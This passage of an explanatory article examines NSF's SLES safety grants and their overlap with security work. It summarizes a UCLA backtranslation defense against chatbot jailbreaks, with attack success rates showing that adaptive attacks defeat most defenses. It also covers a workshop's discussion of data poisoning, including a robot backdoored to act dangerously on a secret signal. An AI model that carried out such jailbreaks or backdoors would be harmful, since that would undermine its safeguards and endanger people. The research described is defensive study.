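None of the 11 summaries mentions protecting a system from a human attacker. The Nebraska and Augusta team came closest to stating NSF's distinction. In Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, safety means protection from "accidental failures" that could lead to hazards such as hitting a cyclist. The team planned a precise language for writing safety requirements, along with software that would check them and give both a yes-or-no answer and a numerical measure of safety. The researchers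 would try their methods on small self-driving cars, according to the award abstract on FindGrants, a grant-listing site.

The Illinois and South Carolina project also concerned accidents. Tucker writes in a University of Illinois article that the researchers wanted a machine to switch between a high-performance learned component and a more dependable alternative. For example, a drone might use the learned component in ordinary flight and the alternative when conditions became too unfamiliar.

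### Adversaries as a testing tool

The SLES rules left it unclear whether researchers could use a simulated adversary to test a system. NSF's choice of projects strongly suggests that they could, because at least three first-round teams planned to look for the worst conditions a machine might face.

The University of Virginia team named its project CRASH, short for "Challenging Reinforcement-learning based Adversarial scenarios for Safety Hardening". *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) starts from the problem that road tests alone cannot reveal rare but critical failures. A simulator can cover far more situations, but somebody still has to design traffic that is realistic, varied and difficult.

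CRASH automates that job. It controls other road users in the simulator and uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to find behavior that makes the self-driving car fail. The researchers then use the failures to improve the car's software. NSF's summary makes the ambitious claim that this will ensure a failure does not happen again, but fixing the failures a search has found does not prove that there are no others.

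CRASH uses hostile drivers to find dangerous traffic situations. Its purpose is to prevent accidents, and it does not depend on anyone wanting to hurt the passengers. But a real driver who deliberately cut in front of a self-driving car could present its software with the same problem, so the research could also help with some attacks. NSF evidently did not interpret its exclusion as a ban on adversarial methods.

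One team at the University of Pennsylvania chose a kitchen robot. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes how it would learn jobs such as cooking pasta and setting a table. The researchers would first write down the order of the steps and what the robot must avoid, then show it visual examples so that it could connect a phrase such as "boil water" to images from its camera. Other software would let the robot check its own work as it went.

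The team also planned stress tests in settings designed to expose failures that could occur in real life. Dinesh Jayaraman, one of the investigators, said that part of the difficulty is knowing where to look for failures. The final trials would take place in simulation and in a mock kitchen.

The other Pennsylvania team, working with Berkeley, wanted to connect training and deployment, which engineers often treat separately. Before deployment, the researchers would train a system on problems they could predict. During deployment, the system would monitor for problems they had not predicted, adapt to them and collect data for the next round of training. The team planned to test this approach with a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue mission over difficult ground.

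Nikolai Matni, who led the project, expected some data to be much more useful than others. A robot may learn far more about safety from slipping on a patch of oil than from walking on flat ground. His team wanted a mathematical theory for measuring that difference. Matni also told Mallon that the training might be adversarial, which meant identifying the worst situation the team expected the robot to meet and making sure it could cope. Security researchers use the same term for training a model on attacks, but in this project it could also cover hazards such as a wet floor.

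### A defense against jailbreaks

Some researchers who may have had SLES money worked on defenses against real attackers. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to protect chatbots from jailbreaks. All four authors were at UCLA, and they credit NSF award 2331966.

That award may be UCLA's part of the SLES project on generative AI. Cho-Jui Hsieh, a coauthor, attended the 2025 workshop for SLES grantees, but this doesn't prove the connection, particularly because the organizers invited many researchers from outside the program.

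Even when a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, the chatbot's answer may still show what the user wanted. The defense uses the answer to recover a plainer request, which the chatbot is more likely to refuse. It has three steps:

1. The chatbot writes an answer without showing it to the user. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. Otherwise, a language model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have led to it. If there are several possibilities, it chooses the most harmful.
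3. The chatbot responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal too. If not, the user gets the original answer.

A poor guess could make the chatbot refuse an innocent question. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues check how well the guess fits the answer. Let S′ be the guessed request and O₁, O₂ and so on be the words or word fragments of the answer. For the first N of these, they calculate the average log-probability that the chatbot would have written them in reply to S′:

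ℓ = (1/N) × Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to N

If ℓ is below a chosen threshold, the system ignores the guess and releases the original answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the defense with 50 harmful requests. One of their attacks automatically rewrites a request many times, using the chatbot's replies to improve each new version. They first ran it against the undefended chatbot and reused the resulting prompts on the defended one. Then they ran it directly against the defended chatbot. The table shows the share of attacks that failed against Vicuna-13B, an open model whose developers had not specifically trained it for safety.

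| Defense | Attack developed without the defense | Attack developed against the defense |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| Random changes to the prompt | 76% | 2% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 80% | 4% |
| Backtranslation | 94% | 56% |

The two older defenses look strong in the middle column but almost useless in the last. Backtranslation did much better, but 44 percent of the attacks succeeded once the attacker could practice. On chatbots with safety training, the defense stopped 76 percent of these attacks for GPT-3.5-turbo and 94 percent for Llama-2-13B.

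The difference between the two columns is the difference between a safety claim and a security claim. A developer who tested the defenses only against a fixed set of prompts would have greatly overestimated how well they work against an attacker who adapts to them.

The experiment was small, so each request counts for two percentage points. Wang and colleagues also measured success generously. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10, and the defense counted as failing only if the answer scored 10. The chatbots date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

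If the award belongs to SLES, the program helped pay for a defense against adversaries, a topic its rules excluded. This would not necessarily mean that the researchers misled NSF. The exclusion applied to proposals, and a project on keeping a chatbot's output within safe limits could easily lead researchers to ask what happens when a user tries to break them.

### The second round

A full list of the second-round awards is hard to find, so their number and total value are unclear. Two appear on the website of the Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization (CPS-VO), an online community for researchers in that field. Both run from October 2024 to September 2027 and are about autonomous machines.

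Purdue University received one of the awards. The project studies self-driving cars and delivery drones that come close to colliding in traffic, according to CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*. These vehicles run several interdependent software modules, so researchers who see a near miss still have to work out which module caused it. In "whitebox" testing, they can examine the software's internal workings as well as its behavior.

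The other award went to the Georgia Institute of Technology as part of a collaborative project. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes the aim as building systems that withstand extreme events while people monitor them for unsafe behavior. The researchers planned to combine model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict what its actions will do, with model-free reinforcement learning, in which it learns which actions work without predicting their effects. They would use the predictions to judge how well a safe course of action would turn out, and then adjust the action.

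Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, who leads the work at Georgia Tech, also studies attackers, but with other people's money. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports three sources of funding:

- $400,000 from NSF for the SLES project;
- $480,000 from the Army Research Office for autonomous systems in conflicts;
- a gift from the software company MathWorks for research on reinforcement learning that stays safe when facing adversaries.

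In Vamvoudakis's Army research, a defender tries to keep a machine operating steadily while an attacker tries to disrupt it. His team assumes that the attacker thinks only a limited number of steps ahead about what the defender will do, whereas many models of such contests assume that the attacker reasons perfectly. In a simulated chase, the team found that planning for these imperfect opponents worked better than assuming that they always made the best move.

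The separation between safety and security appears to have held in how Vamvoudakis divided his work among funders, but the ideas are harder to keep apart. When Georgia Tech explained why the SLES project was needed, it mentioned that a drone's sensors are vulnerable to "infiltration, malfunction, and the environment", and infiltration is normally a security problem.

### AI research in SaTC and elsewhere at NSF

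The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, SaTC's best-known AI project, shows what NSF expected a security program to study. *NSF Announces $78.2 Million to Support Frontiers of Cybersecurity, Privacy Research* (R&D World, 2018) describes a five-year project, begun that year, whose members would defend trained models against adversarial inputs, find rigorous ways to measure the robustness of models and their training data, and study how people might abuse generative models.

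The work on measuring robustness is the closest to SLES, since robustness matters for accidents as well as attacks. Three of the center's six universities (Virginia, Berkeley and Wisconsin-Madison) also took part in the first round of SLES, though not necessarily through the same researchers. The center's award predates SLES by five years, so it is only a rough guide to the AI research that SaTC funded while both programs were running.

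An NSF grant to Fanxin Kong, now at the University of Notre Dame, closely combines security and safety. The project, listed by CPS-VO as *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, is meant to find and diagnose threats to vehicles, especially those that arise while their software is learning, and to make transportation safer by closing these security gaps. It is unclear which NSF program funded the project, but the agency was willing to fund security research for the sake of safety.

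NSF also combined security and safety in initiatives it started after SLES. It announced planning grants for AI test beds, which are places to study AI in realistic conditions, to advance the "safety and security of AI technologies". In 2024, NSF and the Department of Energy supported a pilot program on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Drexel Magazine's *Guardrails for AI Technology* lists five goals for the research, including making systems less vulnerable to attack and developing models that align with society's values. NSF therefore did not apply the SLES exclusion to all of its work on AI safety.

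### The 2025 workshop

On February 26, 2025, SLES investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania to discuss their results and propose directions for future research. Rajeev Alur, who led the kitchen-robot project, organized the meeting. Two of NSF's program contacts for SLES also attended.

One working group tried to define safety. Its members did not find a single definition, but they sorted the ones they discussed into three kinds:

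- safety with respect to the system's state, such as a car that never exceeds the speed limit;
- safety "with respect to adversaries", such as a system that withstands deliberate changes to its inputs;
- safety with respect to people, which includes whether a system can explain its behavior and its limitations.

SLES had excluded research on the adversaries in this list. Another of the four working groups focused on attacks and defenses. It discussed jailbreaks, the theft of models or private data, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to cause bad behavior later. The group thought researchers had paid too little attention to poisoning in robots and in AI agents that use other software. For instance, someone might train a robot to do something dangerous when it receives a secret signal.

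Some of the group's proposals involved interpretability, which SLES had welcomed. Alur and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows which internal parts of a model produce harmful behavior can target them more precisely, and that a defender can use the same knowledge to protect them. A project on interpretability could therefore affect security even if the researchers never mention an attacker.

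They also criticize research on attacks for using narrow and artificial threat models. Researchers who try to fool image-recognition systems often allow only small, mathematically limited changes to an image, but in practice the changes that matter come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. More realistic tests would help both those who study accidents and those who study attacks. The workshop's participants also worried that a system designed around exaggerated worst cases could become too cautious and therefore less safe.

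The workshop's agenda is not evidence that SLES grantees ignored NSF's rule. The organizers thought the program's own investigators represented too few fields, so they invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. The report also proposes future research and does not audit what the grants paid for. But it suggests that the boundary was hard to maintain once a wider group of researchers discussed what safety meant.

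### Where the programs stand

NSF has archived SLES, but some of its projects are still running. Arizona State University's $750,000 share of the first-round reinforcement learning project lasts until September 2027, according to the university's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*. The Purdue and Georgia Tech grants end in the same month.

Researchers can also get NSF money for AI safety without a dedicated program. A later award to Cornell University, described in AI Analytics' *Controlling Generative Models*, supports new ways to control what generative models produce. According to the award's abstract, the work is meant to advance "the field of artificial intelligence safety", but the award is not labeled SLES.

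SaTC remains open to proposals. In a listing updated in October 2026, NSF expected to provide $60 million, compared with about $69 million a year under the 2022 rules. It is unclear whether the new figure is also annual. Individual awards range from $50,000 to $1.2 million. Researchers can apply at any time, but NSF encourages them to apply by January 25, 2027, because later proposals may miss a review panel.

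NSF paused SaTC education proposals in July 2025. It now suggests that applicants try its computing education program or CyberAI SFS, which funds scholarships and new forms of teaching in AI and cybersecurity. Scholarship recipients must work in government AI or cybersecurity jobs for at least as long as they received the money.
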